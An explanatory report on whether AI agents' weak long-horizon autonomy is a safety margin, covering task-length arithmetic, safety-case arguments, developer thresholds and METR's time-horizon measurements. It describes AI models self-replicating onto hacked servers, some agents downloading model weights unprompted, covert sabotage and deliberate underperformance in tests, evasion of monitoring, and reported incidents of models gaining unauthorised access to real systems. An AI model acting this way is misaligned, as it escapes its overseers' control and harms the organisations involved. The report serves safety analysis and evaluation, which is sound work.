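# Weak long-horizon autonomy as a safety margin for capable AI systems

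## What does it mean to call weak autonomy a safety margin?

Current AI systems have weak long-horizon autonomy, meaning that a model that solves an expert's problem in one sitting may still fail at a project that would take the same expert a week. These systems tend to fail in mundane ways, such as losing track of an earlier decision, declaring a half-finished job complete, or drifting from the user's goal. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call the distance between single-step skill and dependable completion of long tasks the "horizon gap". They treat it as an obstacle to useful AI, but AI developers and outside evaluators have also treated it as a source of safety. If causing a particular catastrophe would be a long and difficult project, then a system that cannot finish such projects cannot cause that catastrophe on its own.

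In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic was about to release (METR, 2026). Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier testing. But it sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritize. METR concluded that the model was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate" frontier research and development projects lasting several weeks. This was a judgment based on the trend from earlier models and a little extra information from Anthropic, because METR had too few hard tasks to measure the upper limit of the model's ability.

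Why does this gap exist, when a week's project consists of smaller pieces and the model can do many of them? Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, asked why a 16-hour task isn't just one 8-hour task after another. To answer that, it helps to be exact about what these systems are and what makes a task long.

### Agents, scaffolds and long tasks

A language model alone takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model in a loop: the model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which then chooses the next action. Most actions use tools, for example to run a command, edit a file or search the web. Each pass through the loop is a step. The scaffold (some authors say "harness") is the software around the model, which supplies the tools, the memory, the checks and the loop itself. Chen and colleagues report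 that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold, so any claim about what an agent can do is about the model and scaffold together.

A long-horizon task is a piece of work with many dependent steps that cannot be split into separate short tasks. The dependence matters more than the amount of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page of measurements, does not count solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people (or 1,000 copies of a model) could solve them in parallel in an hour. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

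Task length is easy to confuse with context length and long-term memory. A model's context length is the amount of text it can attend to at once, and long-term memory is information that persists from one step or session to the next. Chen and colleagues point out that both vary independently of the task. A scaffold that keeps summarising its own history can let a model with a short context work through a very long task, though the summaries may drop a detail that later matters. A system with an enormous context may still retain nothing between sessions.

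Reliability is how consistently an agent succeeds when it repeats the same or similar tasks, and an average success rate doesn't show it. Two agents can both score 50% on a set of tasks when one always solves the same half and the other has an even chance on every task every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them with a score, the average over tasks of $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the agent's success rate over several runs of a task. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0. Real agents fall in between. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent built on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

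Besides consistency, Rabanser and colleagues' definition of reliability includes robustness to small changes in wording or surroundings, the ability to tell in advance when a failure is likely, and a limit on how bad the failures are. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found only small overall gains in reliability, although accuracy had risen a good deal. They used two benchmarks with one scaffold each, so other set-ups might give different results. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its output, but may be unacceptable if nobody does.

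An unwatched agent has to check its own work and recover from its errors. Error recovery means noticing a mistake and getting back to a state from which the task can still succeed. For example, a programmer who breaks a build can recover by reading the error message and reverting the change. If an agent instead does three more days of work on top of the broken change, it hasn't recovered, even if every later step is correct.

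### The arithmetic of long tasks

The simplest account of why long tasks are hard needs one line of probability. Suppose a task has $N$ steps, that all of them must succeed, and that each succeeds with probability $p$ regardless of how the others went. Then

$$P(\text{whole task succeeds}) = p^N.$$

Success and failure are equally likely at $N = \ln(0.5)/\ln(p)$ steps. For $p = 0.99$ that is 68.97, so on these assumptions an agent that gets 99 in every 100 steps right is more likely than not to fail a 69-step job.

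| Success per step | Steps at which success falls below one half | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 99% | 69 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,932 | 99% | 90% |

Each extra nine in the left-hand column multiplies the number of steps by about ten. Although 99% and 99.9% look almost the same on a test of single steps, a system at 99% will almost certainly fail a job of several hundred steps, while one at 99.9% has a decent chance of finishing it.

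Recovering from mistakes changes these numbers a great deal. If an agent makes a mistake on one step in a hundred but repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in a thousand ruins the task. The task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693, even though its accuracy on a first attempt hasn't improved. Success on long tasks therefore depends on the rate of unrepaired mistakes.

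Ord used this reasoning to answer the question about the 16-hour task. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's, if the two days are equally hard and failure on either means the project fails. More generally, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord found that a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human fits METR's results on 170 tasks roughly as well as METR's more complicated curve. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

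Ord presented this as a baseline for measuring departures, and left open whether it would hold on other sets of tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) found that two models did the same opening steps less accurately when the whole task had more steps, which contradicts the assumption that steps are independent.

### The margin itself

In engineering, a safety margin is the difference between the load a structure can bear and the load it will meet. Here, it is the gap between what an AI system can do unaided and what a given harm would require. Unlike a bridge, the system is safer the further its abilities fall short of what is required. More worryingly, this margin is a by-product of a shortcoming that AI developers are trying to fix, whereas engineers build margins into bridges on purpose.

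People tend to leave out two parts of the definition, "a given harm" and "unaided". The first matters because a system may fall far short of what one harm requires and exceed what another requires, so a model has no single margin. The second matters because a person can supply what the agent lacks by breaking a project into pieces, checking each piece and restarting the agent when it goes off track. The agent's failures on long solo projects are then a poor guide to what the two can do together.

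Researchers mostly measure an agent's capability by its time horizon, which is the length of task it has a given chance of completing, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would need. METR estimates the time horizon by fitting a curve to the agent's results on more than a hundred software tasks.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a person, not by how long an agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon might finish a job that takes an expert a day in a couple of hours. The horizon is therefore not the time available to step in and stop an agent. An agent that has been running for three days doesn't necessarily have a three-day horizon either, since it may have spent two of them making no progress. The human baseline is a skilled professional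 who is new to the project, like a freelancer or a recent hire, rather than someone who knows the code well.

The success rate used to define a time horizon matters as much as the horizon's length. Ord calculates that if an agent's rate of failure is constant throughout a task, its 99% horizon is about one seventieth of its 50% horizon. An agent that succeeds half the time on 70-hour tasks would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about one hour. The safety margin is therefore much wider than the 50% horizon suggests if a harmful plan has to work on the first attempt, but it may be narrower if the plan can fail many times without consequence.

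### Inability, alignment and safeguards

Weak autonomy is one reason to expect that a system will not cause a catastrophe, and there are others with which it is easily mixed up. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the reasons a developer might give. An inability argument is the claim that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, whatever it or its user intends, even with ample computing power and nobody monitoring it. Their "trustworthiness" argument grants that the system could do the harm and maintains that it reliably behaves as intended; this is the ground that most people call alignment. Their "control" argument rests on safeguards, such as monitoring and restricted access, that would stop the system if it tried. (They add a further ground, deference to trusted AI advisers, for much more powerful systems.)

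An inability argument can rest on weak autonomy or on another limit, such as a model's lack of the knowledge that a harm requires. The safety margin concerns a model that may well have that knowledge, and may be able to do each part of the work, but cannot complete the whole task.

METR used a version of the same division when it studied the internal agents of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. It looked at the risk of a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sorts the evidence into means (whether agents could do it), motive (whether they might attempt it) and opportunity (whether the attempt could succeed against the safeguards in place). METR judged that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to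 make one highly robust against efforts to shut it down. There was therefore a safety margin against the larger harm, but plausibly none against the smaller one.

Developers treat these grounds for safety separately in their reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, makes separate claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other forms of misalignment. The separation is useful because different discoveries would undermine each claim. A better scaffold could invalidate an argument from inability without changing the model's alignment. Evidence that a model schemes against its developers would defeat the argument from alignment, but a developer could still argue that the model is not capable enough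 to succeed.

These grounds are not fully independent, though. Clymer and colleagues note that control arguments also depend on limits on a system's abilities, because safeguards work only if the system cannot get around them. If an agent gets better at long, careful, self-correcting work, the control argument may therefore weaken along with the inability argument. Only the alignment argument is meant to hold however capable the system becomes.

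### How much the margin is worth

Opinions on this differ, and the disagreement is partly about facts and partly about which harms to count.

Those who think the margin is real and large can point to tests on actual work, where agents do much worse than their benchmark scores suggest. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own staff's routine, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would grade a person's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leading models averaged 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

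Others accept that the margin exists but think it is shrinking too fast to rely on for long. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would start with inability arguments and would need other arguments as their systems crossed dangerous thresholds. In its report on rogue deployments, METR expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to grow substantially within months. By November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

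Another view is that the margin, whatever its size, is irrelevant to many harms, because they don't require a long project or because a person is there to keep the project on track. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. Such a break-in is a harm even if the agent could not have sustained a week-long campaign afterwards.

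## Which dangers is the weakness supposed to hold back, and how does the argument run?

Weak autonomy is supposed to hold back dangers that require an AI system to complete long projects, often while people try to stop it. Evaluators call such dangers threat models, which are stated paths from a system's behaviour to a serious harm. Three of them depend heavily on long unaided work: an AI that copies itself outside its developer's control and keeps itself running, an AI that secretly undermines the organisation using it, and AI that takes over AI research, so that new systems improve faster than anyone can check them.

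### An AI that copies and sustains itself

A language model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. To operate outside its developer's control, a model would have to get its weights out, find computers to run them on, install and start the copy, and then keep it running. The first three steps are bounded tasks, and an agent that fails at one can often try again. (Taking weights from a well-guarded developer may be an exception, since a failed attempt can alert the security team.) The last step has no natural end, so planning, persistence and recovery matter most there. The agent needs money or a supply of new machines, must notice when a server disappears, and must plan its next move before somebody shuts it down.

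In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a benchmark called RepliBench around nearly the same stages. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had 20 families of tasks, covering how to obtain resources, copy out weights, deploy them on new computers and persist there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20. But a task counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. If the tries are independent, a model needs only a 6.7% chance on each to reach 50%, because $1-(1-0.067)^{10}\approx 0.5$. RepliBench also scored the stages separately and never required a model to complete them all in one run.

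Air and colleagues, at the nonprofit Palisade Research, tested several stages together. They told an agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model and its scaffold there, and start the copy. An attempt counted as a success if the copy answered requests. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

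| Model | Released | Attempts without a refusal | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 | 33% |

The table excludes the 46 of 82 runs in which GPT-5.4 refused, because an inability argument has to hold even when the model attempts the task. Both companies have since released stronger models.

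The agents often managed to break in, which sounds like the most expert part of the task, but had more trouble finishing the job. Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller open model, took full control of the server in 81% of its runs but produced a working copy in only 13%. For Qwen3.5-122B the figures were 64% and 19%, and the largest drop came when the agent that had broken in handed the copying to a second agent.

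The copies could also repeat the process. Copies of Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of attempts on a second server and 6% on a third. In a separate demonstration, Air and colleagues rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and started Qwen3.6-27B on one of them. It reached the other three in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. That run shows that a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed.

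The servers in these tests were much easier targets than most real servers. Each had one simple vulnerability, no defences and hardware able to run the model, and the researchers had given each machine the address of the next. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) reports the researchers' caution that real networks often have monitoring and other protections. The agents also never had to earn money or survive an attempt to remove them.

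Other researchers have begun to test survival. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) examines whether an agent replicates when an automated process periodically shuts down some of the services the agent has deployed. This test is closer to the open-ended stage than *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark of five tasks that use ordinary command-line tools. But a fixed-length test can cover only part of a process that would have to continue for months.

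### An AI that undermines the organisation using it

Here the AI already has a job, such as writing code for an AI company, and uses its access against its employer. It would have to recognise which work matters and where checks are weak, choose a change that would help it later, and make that change while doing its assigned work convincingly. It would then have to keep the change hidden from reviewers and pursue the same aim across sessions.

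Most of these dangers require planning and persistence. Recovering from a mistake is also harder than in ordinary work, because a saboteur cannot withdraw an alert that a security team has already read. If one detected mistake ends the attempt, the agent's 99% time horizon (the length of task it can complete 99% of the time) matters more than its much longer 50% horizon.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists eight routes to this kind of harm. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, groups them into four pairs: weakening safety research, planting code or data that would help a later misaligned model, escaping or hiding from the company's controls, and undermining other AI developers or governments. The self-replication threat would also begin with escape if the model's weights are secret.

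The routes differ greatly in how much sustained work they need. A group of agents hidden on a company's own computers would have to evade monitoring for as long as the deployment lasted, which METR studied in its report on rogue deployments. "Diffuse sandbagging", or giving slightly less than full effort across a lot of safety research, needs hardly any planning, so poor long-horizon planning is little protection against it.

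For harm from misalignment that appears only in particular situations, Anthropic relies partly on the number of steps a model would have to get right. The essay interprets the reasoning as a claim that current models are not capable enough to do everything needed to cause a catastrophe by one of these routes. As with any long task, each added step lowers the chance of completing the whole. The essay calls this "less of an argument and more of a heuristic", which seems fair. The steps are not independent, since a model that is good at choosing a target is probably also better than average at hiding what it did. Anthropic's case that it would stop such an attempt also depends on several steps: the model must try several times, some tries must happen where there is monitoring, the monitoring must catch at least one, and staff must respond.

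The year before, Anthropic had been more cautious about treating a model's inability as evidence of safety. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) were moderately confident that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. They did not think this and the evidence about the model's goals were enough, so they also examined the main routes to sabotage one by one.

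### AI that automates AI research

Research is a loop of choosing a question, designing an experiment, writing and running the code, interpreting the result and deciding what to try next. Over months, this loop leads to the training of a new model. Because code breaks and training runs fail, running experiments requires persistence and recovery. Choosing questions and interpreting results require planning and judgement, the areas where METR found Claude Mythos 5 lacking.

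Faster AI research could cause harm even if nobody intends it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) raises the concern that new capabilities and risks would appear too fast for existing oversight to identify and control them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) extends the concern to the other threats on the company's list, all of which could develop very quickly if AI research sped up.

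Unlike a self-copying agent, a research agent also has no one trying to remove it. The people it works with restart its crashed runs, correct its direction and pay for its failed attempts. Weak autonomy therefore makes it harder for AI to do all of the research, but does much less to stop AI from making human researchers faster.

### The argument, premise by premise

Clymer and colleagues set out the inability argument in general terms. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked it out for cyberattacks: they started from specific risks, derived test tasks from each, fixed the conditions of the tests, and linked the results back to the claim that the model was not dangerous. Applied to weak autonomy, the argument has five premises:

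1. The harm cannot happen unless the AI completes some task T.
2. Completing T unaided takes at least a certain level of reliability on long work.
3. Tests show that the AI is below that level.
4. The tests brought out the best performance the AI can give.
5. The remaining gap is large enough to cover any improvement before the next test.

If all five hold, the AI cannot yet cause the harm by itself. The last four can be written as one inequality:

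$$\hat{r} + e + g < r^{*}$$

Here $r^{*}$ is the reliability that T requires, $\hat{r}$ is the reliability measured in tests, $e$ is an allowance for ability the tests missed, and $g$ is an allowance for gains before the next test. Using a single number for each is a simplification, but it makes clear that a low test score alone does not establish a safety margin.

Suppose the Palisade task were T and a 50% success rate were enough to be dangerous. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 16%, which leaves a margin of 34 percentage points to cover future gains and any ability the test missed. Its successor, released about three months later, scored 65 points higher. A developer that retests every model before using it would catch such a jump, but one that lets its staff use new models before testing them, or that tests on a fixed schedule, would need a large buffer.

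The premise that the harm requires T means that every route to the harm requires T. Even if a developer shows that an AI cannot hide on the company's servers for a month, the AI might still do comparable damage with one well-placed change to the code. The developer's list of routes therefore has to be complete, or at least include the easy ones.

T is usually too dangerous or too slow to test directly, so evaluators use proxies, which are safer and shorter tasks that resemble part of it. A good proxy is easier than T and tests something T requires. If a model fails the proxy after a serious attempt to bring out its abilities, it should fail at T too, but a pass doesn't show whether it could do T. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes the same point about the company's own tests: some can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them does not establish that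 it has. Opus 4.6's 81% score on Palisade's task therefore doesn't prove that it could survive on the open internet, but evaluators can no longer cite failure on that task as a reason to think it couldn't.

The premise about full performance depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's abilities. OpenAI tests with the best available scaffolds and with versions of the model that rarely refuse. It still treats the results of any one round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people keep finding better scaffolds and techniques, so $e$ in the inequality is never zero.

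The buffer is the hardest part to quantify. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold under its governance framework only because it could not rule out that the model was. This rightly requires evidence that a model is below the threshold, but it does not determine the size of $g$.

### How companies turn this into thresholds

A threshold is the level of ability that a company has decided in advance would be too much. Anthropic's current policy took effect in July 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's account of its preparations to release a new model, still used the framework's existing wording for the critical cybersecurity threshold.

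| Threat model | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and sustaining itself | No separate threshold since February 2026 | A research category, with no threshold that blocks release |
| Covert sabotage | An AI that people rely on heavily, with wide access and moderate capacity for autonomy and subterfuge, could plausibly make a later catastrophe much more likely | Research categories for long-range autonomy, for underperforming in tests and for undermining safeguards |
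| Automated AI research | AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or probably causes the pace of AI progress to double | High: like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated research |

Neither company expresses its autonomy threshold as a time horizon or a success rate. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet give much detail about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. So $r^{*}$ in the inequality is a verbal description, and somebody has to judge whether a model's test results fit it.

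The research thresholds are more exact about speed. Anthropic defines doubling the pace as making two years of ordinary progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve by a factor of three in a year, their combined effect is a factor of nine, and at double the pace it would be $9^2$, or 81. Doubling the pace takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice as much research does not necessarily produce twice as much progress. OpenAI's critical threshold is either an AI agent that is better at research than any human scientist, or a new generation of models produced in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, with that speed sustained for several months.

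Companies have come to treat self-replication as less decisive. Air and colleagues trace how Anthropic first made it a trigger for stricter safeguards, demoted it to a "checkpoint" in 2024, and dropped it from those thresholds in February 2026. Anthropic released the model that scored 81% on the Palisade task that same month. Its risk report still includes escape as one of eight routes, but success at replication no longer triggers anything by itself. OpenAI made a similar change in 2025, moving replication and long-range autonomy into research categories. It explained that the threat models for both were not yet mature enough for the fuller treatment.

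Long-range autonomy still matters in OpenAI's scheme, which defines it as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient to realise one of its high-risk threat models, such as a cyberattack. "Lack of Autonomous Capability" is one of five claims a developer could make to show that a misaligned model is safe enough. OpenAI lists safeguards that would support the other four, such as monitoring or restricted permissions, but none for this one, because the only possible support is a test that the model fails.

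OpenAI's governance framework, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, describes three tiers of loss of control. At the lowest tier, a model reliably completes complex tasks but falls short of human experts. At the middle tier, it roughly equals an expert on complex, sustained work and can reliably evade detection. At the highest tier, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for extended periods. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

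In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind approached misalignment by looking for the point at which a model could reason about means and ends well enough to undermine human control if nobody added safeguards. It called this level exploratory and set no rule for how much risk to accept. Version 3.1 followed in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on Substack, reports that the company merged misalignment and AI research into one domain and added a new kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level. The commentary welcomes the new thresholds but criticises the framework's continued reliance on internal judgement.

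The consequences of crossing a threshold differ too. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and at Critical it halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. For covert sabotage, it commits to describing its models' abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that sabotage will not happen, but accepts that this argument may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations".

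### Which premise is most exposed

An agent could be quite unreliable and still spread, provided that its failures didn't get it caught, which weakens the assumption that self-replication needs high reliability. If each copy makes $a$ attempts on average before somebody shuts it down, and each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the number of copies tends to grow whenever $a \times p$ is greater than 1. At Opus 4's 6% success rate, that takes about 17 attempts per copy, and at Opus 4.6's 81% it takes two. Defended servers would lower $p$, and alert defenders would lower $a$, so these figures are not a forecast of an outbreak. The initial theft remains a harder barrier for a model with secret weights, but anyone can download an open-weight model. Some agents in the Palisade tests downloaded the Qwen weights from a public website without any suggestion that they should.

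For covert sabotage, the vulnerable premise is that testing brought out the model's full ability. An AI that deceives its overseers, as the threat model supposes, might also deliberately underperform in the tests meant to show that it is harmless. OpenAI's answer is to use testing methods that overcome this or, failing that, to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* identifies the claim that models lack strong covert capabilities as the most important in Anthropic's report, since many of the later claims rely on the absence of observed misconduct as evidence that there is little to find. If that claim were wrong, the evidence about both ability and alignment would weaken. A developer can also misjudge a model that isn't hiding anything. Constantin reported that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company was not monitoring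 the model that broke into the AI company Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do.

It is hard to show through testing that a model is below the threshold for automated research. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the report of that name, notes that Anthropic's best task-based evaluations of research ability have saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the top for the tests to set an upper limit on their ability. A company can instead track the pace of its own progress, but OpenAI describes faster progress between model generations as a "lagging indicator". It becomes visible only after the acceleration that the threshold was meant to anticipate has begun.

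## How is the ability to finish long tasks measured?

Anthropic and OpenAI describe their autonomy thresholds in words, so judging whether a model has reached one requires a separate measure of how much it can do alone. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known measure, METR's time horizon. David Rein, a co-author, said on episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the motive was a gap in AI abilities. AI systems could already answer questions that very few people can, yet they often failed at chores only slightly harder than booking a flight. Benchmarks made of ever harder questions miss those failures. METR tried to exclude the effect of expertise by timing people who already had it, hoping that the remaining differences between tasks would reflect something like the number of actions each one takes.

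### Tasks and human times

METR starts from a set of tasks with written instructions and a program that scores the result. The set called Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a software developer seconds, and 157 come from a collection called HCAST, whose tasks take between about a minute and 30 hours. The other five are day-long problems in machine-learning research from a benchmark called RE-Bench. Examples from the original paper give a sense of the scale:

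| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing financial trades about 30 times faster by writing code for graphics chips |

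METR then hires people to attempt the tasks, mostly professionals in software, machine learning and security with about five years' experience. They work in the same environment as the agents, and METR pays bonuses for success and speed. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If three people succeed in one, two and eight hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 8, or about 2.5 hours, whereas the ordinary average is about 3.7. Rein explained that some people take far longer than others, and their times would dominate an ordinary average.

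Unlike the other tasks, the RE-Bench tasks are open-ended. People get about eight hours to do as well as they can, and an agent succeeds if it reaches their average score.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of tasks have no usable human time, so METR relies on an expert's estimate for them. Human timings are scarcest for the long tasks. METR has them for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and these 31 tasks matter most for the strongest models.

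On METR's tasks, the time a human needs is a good predictor of how hard a task is for AI systems. In the original study, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in models' average success rates. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, had doubts about this measure because multiplying 67 by 34 and solving a simple differential equation may each take a capable person a couple of minutes, yet the equation seems harder. The prediction also doesn't work everywhere. In a note on the method's limits for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa mentions a set of paid freelance programming jobs on which the price of a job didn't correlate with a model's success. Price ought to track the hours a job takes, and Kwa didn't know why there was no correlation.

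### From test results to a horizon

METR chooses a scaffold and adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks. It then runs the agent six times on each test task (about eight in the original study). Each run counts as a pass or a fail, so an agent that completes most of a long task usually scores the same as one that makes no progress.

METR next fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

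$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do a task, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $b$ is the steepness. When $t = h$, the fraction is one half for any $b$. METR chooses the $h$ and $b$ that make the agent's results most likely, after reducing the weight of tasks that resemble each other. A family of nine similar tasks counts only three times as much as a single task.

Solving the formula for 80% success gives

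$$t_{80} = \frac{h}{4^{1/b}}$$

In the original study, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. The ratio is about four, so $b$ is close to 1, and the curve predicts about 20% success on four-hour tasks. A smaller $b$ makes the curve shallower and widens the gap between the two horizons.

The 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers. Kwa points out that an agent's estimated 80% horizon can go down when the agent gets better at tasks it usually fails, because the curve becomes flatter. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require about 300 varied tasks at every length.

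The logistic curve is convenient, but it doesn't describe how agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a set of math problems and compared the logistic curve with one in which success decays exponentially with the time humans take to solve a problem. The two curves ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar time horizons.

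METR gives each horizon a 95% interval, which it calculates by redrawing the task families, tasks and runs at random many times and refitting the curve each time. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on the original suite was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa could not tell whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

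### Running out of hard tasks

METR can estimate an agent's horizon well when its suite has many tasks that the agent usually passes and many that it usually fails. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, usually failed few of the tasks. METR estimated its horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave the interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and said it was so wide because the benchmark was nearly saturated.

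On 3 March 2026 METR removed a penalty on steep curves from its software, because it made every fit slightly too shallow. The 12-hour figure includes this correction, which shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, to its public page, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so there is very little data on where success drops off for a model at that level, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. METR has since moved to a newer suite, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

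Alexander Barry, in a March 2026 note for METR, tried out other reasonable ways of analysing the same data. Opus 4.6, then the model nearest the top of the suite, was the most sensitive to them:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
| Correction for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
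| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the correction for errors | 5 h 20 min |

The 9-hour figure is odd because giving the model credit for extra successes shortened its horizon. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so when a model fails a few of them, the fitted curve has to be shallower and crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures the curve is steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon to 9 hours but nearly doubles the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

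The drop on private tasks shows how much a few tasks can affect a result. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving it out changes most models' results little. But Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 100% of its runs on four public RE-Bench problems, where Opus 4.5 had passed between none and half. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry thought the scores were genuine.

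Barry estimated that 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. There is a good chance that the longest recorded times are too long, which inflates the horizons of models that can do those tasks. Barry's estimate of this effect was very uncertain, and was consistent with both no reduction in the horizons and a 60% reduction. All the figures in the table lie within Cotra's interval, though the lowest only just does.

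### When an agent cheats

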